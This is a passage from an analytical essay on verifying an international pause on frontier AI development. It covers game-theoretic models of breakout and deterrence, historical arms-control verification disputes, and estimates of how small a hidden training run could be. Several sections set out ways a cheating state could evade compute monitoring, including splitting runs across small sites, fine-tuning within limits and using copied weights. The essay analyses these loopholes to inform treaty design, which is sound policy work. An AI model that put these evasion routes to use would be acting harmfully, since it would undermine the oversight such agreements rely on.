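time to catch a halted leader         ln(1 + u) / δ,   where u = δ × G0 / a
catch-up time divided by lead         (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u
```

The quantity u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress at that point, u is 4. The last line then gives the time needed to close the lead, divided by the lead, as 5 × 1.61 / 4, or about 2, so a six-month lead takes about 12 months to close. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, the ratio would be 1 and closing the lead would take six months.

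Those formulas assume that the follower's own research runs at constant speed. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as models improve, and diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. He worked backward to both figures from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a lead of four to eight months would take roughly 12 months to close. With the constant-speed formula, the same judgment implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

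### Why the time runs down during a pause

Companies can still build data centers to serve customers during a pause on stronger models. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, four times the compute only doubles the pace of research. Research capacity therefore doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 faces the same gap as one that started on the first day, but has twice the research capacity. Its breakout time falls by less than half, to 8.61 months, because diffusion supplies most of the early progress and does not grow with compute.

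| Month in which the secret effort starts | Breakout time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Comparing the two countries' models would reveal no change over those two years, because the follower would still be six months behind. The deterrence threshold would also still be 32%, since it depends only on payoffs. But by the end, the monitors would have less than half as long to detect a secret effort in time. If they kept working at the rate that gave them a 32% chance at the start, their chance would be 24% for an effort begun in month 12 and 17% for one begun in month 24. A fixed deadline would also become outdated. A finding ten months into a secret effort would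 meet a 12-month standard but come too late for an effort begun in month 12.

The agreement ends when the monitoring needed to deter a secret effort costs more than either government will pay, even though such monitoring is still possible. In the example, deterrence requires a monthly finding rate of 0.383 divided by the response window in months, and each government will pay for at most 0.0556 findings a month. The two rates are equal when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's breakout time falls below this in month 18.9.

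### What moves the date

Gan first varies the cost of monitoring and the response time, which is zero in the main example. The table shows the last month in which the agreement can hold:

| Cost of one unit of finding rate | Immediate response | One-month response | Two-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 (half) | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| 27 (main example) | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| 54 (double) | never | never | never |

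In the main example, each month of response time shortens the agreement's life by about four months. Each month of delay requires one more month of breakout time, and near the end of the agreement breakout time is falling by about a month every four months. Given how long governments took to react to past violations, an immediate response is a generous assumption. At double the cost, the critical window would be 13.8 months, more than the 12 available on the first day. The 31.8 in the top row marks the end of the example, not a failure of the agreement, because by then too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout.

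Compute growth matters about as much as money. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last workable month would be 10.9. The assumed speed of AI progress hardly matters. If the step from automated programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field took 36 months instead of 18, the last workable month would move only from 18.9 to 19.1.

Gan also considers a clause that would make an agreement more valuable by committing both countries to the same amount of safety research, checked by inspectors. In his simulation, the clause lowers the chance of catastrophe under a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of 32%. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk that the game assigns to restraint, which raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Each government is then less tempted to cheat and will accept a higher monitoring cost. The critical window falls to 5.44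 months and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The clause is worth including as long as it raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%.

### Rivals who are nearly equal

In Gan's main example, the follower's own research equals what just 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, which does not obviously describe China. When Gan narrows the gap between the two countries, warning time reaches zero sooner, and in several cases it is zero from the start.

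| Rivals | Breakout time at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | never |
| Equal rivals, a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | never |
| Equal rivals, a nine-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
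| Equal rivals, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, because it has more compute now than the leader had when it made the same progress. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible by reducing the critical window to 3.45 months, but Gan's formula implies that the agreement would last only about five months.

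When two countries have equal models, a cheater takes the lead as soon as it makes any progress, so no monitoring could be quick enough if any lead were decisive. Gan asks how large a lead must be before the other side cannot recover, and measures it in months of full-speed progress. If six months is enough, no agreement can start. If it takes 12, both countries have a year of warning at first and the agreement lasts until month 12.4. The estimate of how long restraint between equals could last therefore depends largely on how large a lead is thought to be decisive.

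Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond to a secret effort by the leader, and the 18.9 months depend on this. If compute growth shortened that time as well, and 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, the agreement would end in month 12.4 here too. If the leader expected to win 55% of strategic control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from restraint, and the last workable month would be 10.8.

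### How much weight the dates can bear

The 6.89-month figure rests on an illustrative calibration and assumed payoffs, so the date could be almost anything. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from growing research capacity and a fixed gap, and it appears in every variation above that starts with a window. Gan also replaces the risks in the game with those from his own simulation, where an open race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A leader that discovered cheating would then rather keep waiting than race, and a follower that knew this would not fear discovery. Six months of safety research make a race survivable enough for the leader's threat to race to be believable, so the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the simulated race carries a 28% risk instead, the threat is believable at once but restraint is worth less, and the agreement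 ends in month 0.1.

The definition of breakout is a bigger weakness. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader. But if the leader waits out all 36 months and then restarts, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. Gan acknowledges that a follower's breakout would not be decisive in this calibration if arriving first were what counted. His date applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it for a cyberattack before the leader recovered. FPRI raised the same objection about Iran's single bomb, and it is stronger here because it removes the danger from that follower altogether. It does not remove the danger from near-equals,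 whose own research keeps up.

### Ways to stop or outrun the clock

The obvious way to keep warning time from shrinking is to stop compute from growing. In Gan's model, warning time shrinks only because research capacity increases, so if capacity stayed level, an effort begun in month 24 would take as long as one begun on the first day. The limits on Iran's centrifuge research were meant to work the same way. Capping AI chips would be expensive because the same chips serve paying customers, and it would not stop algorithms from improving. The MIRI team cites a threefold annual fall in compute needs. If that continued during a pause, it would be equivalent to compute doubling every seven or eight months, which is not much slower than Gan assumes. The team would also restrict research on algorithms, but research is probably harder to monitor than hardware.

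Slowing diffusion would give the leader more time from the start. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's breakout time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months. Plan A's research transparency would speed up diffusion. It might make cheating easier to spot, but it would also leave a cheat with less to discover.

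A scheduled restart instead limits how long a cheater has. A follower that needs 12 months to catch up cannot do so during a 12-month pause unless it starts on the first day and nothing goes wrong. Gan's figures imply that, in the main example, shrinking breakout time would not undermine a pause of up to about 26 months. The agreement would otherwise fail at month 18.9, when a breakout takes 6.9 months, but by then less than that would remain of the pause. The drawback is less time for safety research. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race, 27% after a mutual pause of 12 months, 7% after 24 and 2.3% after 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower carries on, the 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk. Renewing the pause would not restore the original breakout time, since compute would have kept growing in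 the meantime.

Cheaper monitoring has the largest effect in the table of costs, and it may be the most realistic reply, because engineers can work on it before any agreement exists. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that the vast majority of the methods they examine need years of research first. Physical inspections could begin at once and often substitute for the missing technology. Engineers could probably design and test one version of the tamper-resistant processor that Aarne and Petrie describe in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. If they started only when a pause began, it might be ready around month 24. If it then halved the cost of monitoring, which nobody has shown it would, both governments would again prefer the agreement to racing, but they would first have to get through about five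 months in which each would rather race.

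## The view that no achievable detection would hold rivals to restraint

Shrinking warning time would end an existing agreement, but many skeptics doubt that rivals would ever reach one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, mocks academics who write as though hostile states would limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep diplomacy going. If so, even excellent detection would change little.

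Skeptics can argue that the gains from winning an AI race may be so large that no chance of being caught would deter cheating, that monitoring may expose secrets governments value more than restraint, and that politicians may never agree on how much certainty is enough.

### When second place is worth nothing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the argument about the prize as a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. A working system is worth V and costs I to deploy. The system behaves as its makers intend with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each country loses D, whichever of them deployed it. If the system works, the country that comes second gets a share S of its value.

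```
deploying first    L = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
coming second      F = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D
```

The expected cost of a catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines. It therefore cancels when Tan looks for the value of V at which a country is indifferent between leading and following:

```
preemption threshold (L = F)              V = I / ((1 − 2S) × π)
deployment is worth its own risk (L = 0)  V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π)
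```

Once V passes the preemption threshold, each country rushes to deploy, however large D is. Between the two values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With I = 1, π = 1/2 and S = 0, his formulas give:

| Cost of a catastrophe to each country (D) | Preemption threshold | Value at which deployment is worth its risk | Share for second place that would close the gap |
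|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 45% |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 49.5% |

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country whose missiles would survive an attack can wait safely because it can threaten a second strike. Waiting is then worth about zero instead of −(1 − π) × D. The harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In Tan's AI race, the loser cannot strike back, and a country that waits would still suffer from its rival's mistake.

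Fear can even speed up the race. Suppose each country thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%. The preemption threshold falls from 2 to 1 when D is 10 and to zero when D is 20, at which point each country would deploy at once to protect the world from its rival's system.

Two assumptions produce these results. The first is winner-takes-all (S near zero), which makes leading much better than following. The second is that somebody always deploys. The catastrophe cancels only because the model compares leading with following and leaves out the outcome in which neither country deploys. In the example with V = 6 and D = 10, deploying first is worth −3, coming second is worth −5, and both countries get 0 if neither deploys. A country would then hold back as long as it thought its rival less than 60% likely to deploy. With D at 100, it would hold back unless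 it thought its rival at least 96% likely to deploy. Once restraint is a possible outcome, a larger disaster makes it easier to sustain, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

Tan defends the omission by saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. He contrasts it with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which models the choice before a race begins and finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The disagreement is therefore partly about what each government expects the other to do, and detection can change those expectations.

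Tan partly agrees. If monitoring reliably shows that a rival cannot deploy for a long time, a country no longer has to hurry and can weigh the risk properly. But he argues that the same information is dangerous near the end of the race, because a government that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in self-defense. He would pair verification with a promise to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need at least 45% of it, and the promise is hard to believe because the winner would have to hand over that share after gaining the power to refuse.

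An agreement that stopped both countries well short of the finish would keep them in the phase where monitoring calms the race, but only while breakout takes a long time. If V were 20 and D were 10, deploying would be worth 4, and a country would do it even if it were sure its rival would wait. Detection would then have to come during development and lead to a response that stops the work. In Gan's model, too, no monitoring could be quick enough if the rivals were so close that any lead was decisive. The skeptics are right about that case, but nobody has shown that the United States and China are in it.

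### What monitoring gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, look for the obstacle in monitoring itself. In their model one state could arm and the other could respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. The first state decides each round whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to arm in secret. Leaving out the discount on future rounds, their condition for a deal that it would keep is:

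```
chance that cheating comes to light × total value created by the deal
      ≥  chance that arming succeeds × gain from being armed − cost of arming
```

Cheating becomes known either when monitors find it or when the new weapon appears. The condition sets a minimum level of monitoring, called the *transparency requirement*. If spies and satellites provide that much monitoring, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, the state that might arm has to let the other inspect it.

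Inspectors may also learn where to aim missiles, whom to bribe and which defenses are weak. If they learn too much, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum level of openness, the *security requirement*. A deal needs a level of openness between the minimum and this maximum, and often none exists.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, a deal is always possible and doesn't require perfect monitoring. This holds even if the cheater could arm fast and the other side would respond slowly, because a state caught at once is in the same position as if there had been no deal. This counts against the idea that a large enough prize rules out agreement by itself. But the model assumes that rounds are short and that little arming can succeed in any one of them, so it is less reassuring if a secret AI effort could finish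 before anyone noticed it.

Three historical cases support the theory:

- **Iraq.** Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the office that had hidden the weapons programs also guarded him. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.
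- **Between the world wars.** The great powers limited large warships without inspections, since spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build. They reached no deal on armies or air forces, where civilian pilots, mechanics and factories could quickly turn to war. Checking those would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that they would reveal how few supplies it had.
- **The Cold War.** The INF Treaty settled for narrower inspections than the unlimited ones that Washington did not want at home. At one Soviet factory a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

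Coe and Vaynman point out that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. In Iraq, distrust of Saddam might have prevented a settlement even without the trade-off. The missile treaty shows that the trade-off can be eased, in that case by better design and by a Soviet political decision that the military's secrecy mattered less than the military claimed.

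*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs. It borrows a comparison from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to tell from civilian buildings, and fermenters, which may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI data centers lie in between, because they are visible from outside but one cluster may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers. To check that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organizes its work.

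The skeptics' best point is that better tools may not help. Software that spots a forbidden run can also be used to draw conclusions from harmless-looking records, and future software may extract more from stored data. Daley fears a loop in which governments worried about spying share less, the gaps create doubt, and the doubt leads to demands for more intrusive checks.

The reply is that monitoring could be designed to reveal only whether a rule was kept, for example through cryptographic evidence from the chips, much as the missile sensor was used to settle a single question. Daley asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites experiments that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that such checks would withstand a hostile state. These methods could ease the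 trade-off at declared sites but would do little about undeclared ones, where a government would still have to rely on its own intelligence or ask for access to places its rival says are irrelevant.

### How much certainty is enough

The number of inspections became a central dispute in the negotiations to ban all nuclear tests. Earthquakes and underground explosions can look alike on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The figures below, in inspections a year, come from Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), Time's *world test ban chronology*, the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* and the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the final talks.

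| Date | American figure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 1959 | 100, in internal discussion | no number offered |
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | – | none |

Daley calls the figures of three and seven inspections political judgments, not technical results. The American figure of 20 had some technical basis, since it would have sampled a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. But seismology does not establish that a fifth is enough. If inspectors had chosen among the tremors at random and the Soviet Union had hidden five tests in a year, 20 inspections would have had a 68% chance of catching at least one test, seven a 31% chance, and three a 14% chance. Good intelligence about where to look would have raised all three chances.

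American officials disagreed about the standard. In March 1959 Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, reported that President Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence", according to Burr and Montford. John McCone, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that this was a new idea, and that June he suggested that even 100 inspections would not quite be enough. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system. Officials in the Kennedy administration also disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, although Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

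Technical findings did matter, including wrong ones. In 1958 an international conference of experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The US Air Force then reported that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes, which strengthened the case for more inspections. The Air Force had overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that the error became known only years later.

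The dispute was also about secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". On July 15, 1963, he withdrew his offer. The negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which needed no inspections, and signed it on August 5. Underground tests stayed legal and became routine. Burr and Montford argue that by allowing them, the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to keep developing weapons.

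The argument over verification continued as instruments improved. By the time Burr and Montford wrote, monitors could detect nuclear tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability, but Republican senators had blocked the later comprehensive treaty, and George W. Bush had said that nobody could verify or enforce it. A limit on AI training would face similar questions about how large a run monitors must catch, how reliably and how soon. Its opponents could raise the standard whenever monitors came close to meeting it.

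But a political standard can also help an agreement. Eisenhower was ready to accept imperfect checks, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, argued that the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one. In 1963, disagreement about how inspections would work was also an obstacle, along with the gap between three and seven. Vaynman later found, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control between adversaries.

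AI negotiators might copy the compromise of 1963 and limit only what they can see, such as very large training runs. This would have the same drawback, that progress could continue outside the treaty. Daley notes that developers can make a model more capable without a new training run by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

### When each side expects the other to race

Even if the two governments overcame these obstacles and monitoring reached the deterrence threshold, racing would remain a stable outcome. In Gan's worked example, an open race is worth 1.0 to each country. A country that holds back while its rival secretly advances gets 0.6, or 1.0 if it finds out in time and restarts. Holding back against a racing rival is therefore never worth more than racing, however good the monitoring.

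Better detection can still make restraint more likely, because it reduces how much each side has to trust the other. If a country thinks its rival will comply with probability r, and detection probability is q, then in Gan's example:

```
holding back is worth    r × 2.5 + (1 − r) × [q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 0.6]
advancing is worth       r × [q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2] + (1 − r) × 1.0
```

Setting the two equal gives the least confidence a country needs before holding back is the better choice:

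| Detection probability | Least confidence needed that the rival will comply |
|---|---|
| 32% (the deterrence threshold) | 100% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 3% |

At the threshold, any doubt about the rival would tip a country toward racing, which weakens the case for a moderate standard. The confidence each country needs in its rival's compliance falls quickly as the detection probability rises above the threshold. The governments in the example would pay for a detection probability of at most 49%, and at that level each would need to think its rival a little more than one-third likely to comply. Even that much confidence could be hard to reach after years of open competition.

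### Evidence that would count against the skeptics

The lack of an AI treaty so far is weak evidence for or against this view, because neither government has announced that it wants to limit frontier training. Past agreements are only partial counterexamples. The naval treaties held for over a decade, but battleships offered no prospect of permanent supremacy, and nuclear treaties relied on each side's ability to strike back.

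How long leads in AI last is evidence of how much coming first is worth. If followers kept catching up within months, and a lead gave no lasting military advantage, second place would be worth far more than Tan assumes. It would be stronger evidence if a government that believed it was ahead still accepted a verified limit on its best systems, especially if it kept to the limit after learning that its rival was catching up.

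A joint trial could test the trade-off between transparency and security. Each country would hide forbidden training runs in a monitored data center while its analysts tried to extract secrets from the other's records. If the monitors caught enough runs to deter cheating and the analysts learned little, both sides could accept that level of openness at declared sites, and Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict a deal if undeclared sites were not a serious gap. The two governments would need to write down the required detection probability and deadline before seeing the results. If they then accepted a system that met the standard, they would have done what the test-ban negotiators could not, but if they raised the standard, the skeptics' political argument would look much stronger.

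## How small and how fast a dangerous secret effort could be

A detection standard sets a probability and a deadline, but monitors also need to know what to look for, and this is the first point on which analysts disagree. Those who expect detection to work tend to picture a large industrial project that runs tens of thousands of chips for months and gives a rival many chances to notice. Those who worry about shrinking warning time expect the same result to take fewer chips every year, until a few racks in an ordinary building would be enough.

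### Size against time

Take a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the inputs to AI development, gives roughly that figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it lists. Chips never reach their rated speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Assume that each H100-equivalent manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rating:

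```
time = training FLOP / (chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)
     = 5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14)
     = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or 145 days
```

With 10,000 chips the same run takes about four years. But if efficiency triples every year, the rate the MIRI team cites, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.7 × 10^26 in a year and 1.9 × 10^25 in three years.

| H100-equivalents | Run starts today | In one year | In two years | In three years |
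|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 48 days | 16 days | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 5 months | 54 days |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 13 years | 4.4 years | 18 months |

A project with 10,000 chips could finish in 27 months, instead of the four years in the second row, by waiting about 16 months for algorithms to improve and then training for 11. Its chips can sit idle during the wait, drawing no power. With 1,000 chips, the best plan takes 4.3 years. At this rate of progress, each tenfold cut in the number of chips adds about two years. Waiting works only if somebody else improves the algorithms in the meantime, so a ban on algorithm research that held everywhere would remove the advantage.

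A government could also train secretly at a site it has already declared, so hidden capacity matters only if the checks on declared sites work. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the most computing power of any data center Epoch AI tracks, holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and could finish the run in 13 days.

### How firm the inputs are

Few companies publish the size of their training runs, so Epoch AI infers it from remarks about cost, model sizes and comparisons with related models. Epoch's best estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. A run at the low end would take 10,000 H100-equivalents a month, and one at the high end more than nine months. Epoch calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the larger Claude Opus 4 speculative.

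The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year on that trend after Grok 4 would mean a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100-equivalents two years. Extrapolating past trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, up from one in February 2025. But the size of a run only loosely predicts capability. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' better algorithms. A cheater with good algorithms could probably match Grok 4 with a smaller run.

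The 40% speed is somewhat high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for the long first stage of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links, and less for the reinforcement learning that follows. At 15–35%, the run on 100,000 chips would take 5.5 to 13 months.

Algorithmic progress is the least certain input. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, a training run that takes 10,000 chips four years today could take them 24 days next year. The estimates vary partly because of how they are made. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models by capability, starts with the first model in each group whose training compute is known, and then tracks each later model that used less compute than any before it. A single unusually efficient model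 can change such an estimate a lot. Some efficient models also learned from the outputs of larger ones, so part of the measured gain may come from those larger models rather than from better algorithms. That would make the high estimates misleading for a developer starting from scratch, but less so for a cheater that has a strong model to learn from.

The average rate of progress also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the required operations 7.2-fold by itself, equal to about two years of normal progress. They fear that another such jump could come with little warning.

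The final run is also only part of the work. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and put 9.6% of it into the final runs of released models. Two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, had shares of 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Spending is a fair proxy for chip time, which a hidden project has to conceal. If a hidden project divided its chip time in the same way, completing the 145-day example run and the work around it would occupy 100,000 H100-equivalents for about four years at OpenAI's ratio and 21 months at MiniMax's. Those totals are too high for one model, since each company's budget covered everything it worked on, but 145 days is too low for a developer that starts without a proven recipe.

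### Splitting the work between sites

A cheater can spread its chips across many sites. Newer training methods let each site train its own copy of the model and combine the changes only occasionally, so the links between sites can be much slower. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Twenty such sites would hold the 100,000 chips in the example. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect remote sensing to become unreliable below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and each site would be about half that size.

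Companies have legitimate reasons to develop distributed training methods. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI notes that if runs stop getting longer, developers could spread them over more clusters instead. *The Closing Window* lists 2026 papers on efficient distributed training by frontier companies and smaller groups, but it still treats a dangerous run across many small, individually permitted clusters as something that further advances might allow.

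The MIRI draft tries to close this route by counting any chips that work together over a network as one cluster, regardless of location, and by limiting both the memory and the speed of unmonitored clusters. The memory limit helps because a site that trains its own copy must hold the whole model. Reaching 10,000 chips would take 625 clusters of 16. A state could probably build that many, but each would need a building, staff and a cover story, and the slow links between them would lengthen training. For now, a handful of mid-sized sites looks like the more practical way to hide a large run.

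### Starting from a paused frontier or from copied weights

In the example so far, the cheater trains a model from scratch. But a government that cheated during a mutual pause would have its country's best existing models and much of what the rival has published.

A company that already knows what works needs fewer experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can learn from publications and rumors, train on a stronger model's outputs, or find out that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share does not fit, because it looks much like OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

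Starting from an existing model also saves most of the training run. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One percent of the example run is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform in 145 days, the same time the full run takes on 100,000. Ordinary fine-tuning adapts a model to a task and seldom moves it past the frontier, so 1% is closer to a lower bound than an estimate of the compute a breakout needs.

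The distance to the frontier may also be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a six-month gap is about a fourfold difference in effective compute. A follower that could already carry out a large run would need only a few times more compute to catch up, and less with each month that algorithms improved while the leader was paused. This short distance is partly why Gan's follower catches a paused leader within a year.

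Copied weights could make training unnecessary. *The Closing Window* notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few chips in a single cluster. If it were good enough at AI research, whoever held a copy could use it to find better algorithms without any large training run. A government also could not prove that it had deleted such a model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and nobody can reliably verify that all of them are gone. A pause that begins after such a model exists would therefore have to monitor the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

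Under Plan A, a defector's head start could grow very large. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, points out that companies would keep publishing algorithms that a joint body judged too dangerous to use. A defector could apply all of them almost at once. Computing power would meanwhile grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. On those figures, an intelligence explosion that would take a year at the start of the pause would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These times apply to a party that seizes or secretly misuses declared data centers. A project confined to hidden chips would gain from the banned algorithms but not from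 the new hardware.

### What the proposed limits assume

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four give numerical limits: the MIRI draft, a global "pause button" for computing power by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last two also limit the speed of a cluster, and the table converts those limits into H100s at their rated speed. The table's last column applies the 40% from the example.

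| Proposal | Bans runs above (FLOP) | Licenses or monitors runs above (FLOP) | Largest cluster outside licensing or monitoring | What that cluster can do in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | 16 H100s | 2 × 10^23 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | no limit given | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 100 H100s | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 1,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^25 |

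The two looser proposals would ban only runs at least about twice the size of Grok 4's, on the assumption that a licence can make anything smaller acceptable. The smallest effort they treat as a concern is about 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete in a month. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs from that level up. In the MIRI proposal, Scher and colleagues would start the ban at a run that 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish in a month. They set it so low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because they expect algorithms to improve before any agreement takes effect.

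The last column shows how much computation each proposal would leave unwatched. In a year, the largest unlicensed cluster under Aguirre's proposal could perform enough operations to train three models the size of DeepSeek-R1. The largest under Miotti's could perform a third of the operations needed to train one, and the largest under MIRI's a twentieth. Given the evidence about fine-tuning and copied weights, the limit of 1,000 chips looks too high for a lasting pause, whatever its merits as a licensing rule.

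Even the strictest draft is weak against a cheater that starts from an existing model. It caps further training at 10^23 FLOP, which a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach in about six months. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any modification, however small, that makes a model more capable. That rule would cover this cheater, but a rival could not check compliance by counting operations. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly expects that checking only a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, will not be enough.

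The highest and lowest bans differ by a factor of 1,000, which threefold yearly progress would cover in a little over six years and sixtyfold yearly progress in 20 months. Any fixed threshold would therefore need regular revision. Under the MIRI draft, the head of its technical body could lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

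### Must a dangerous effort be large?

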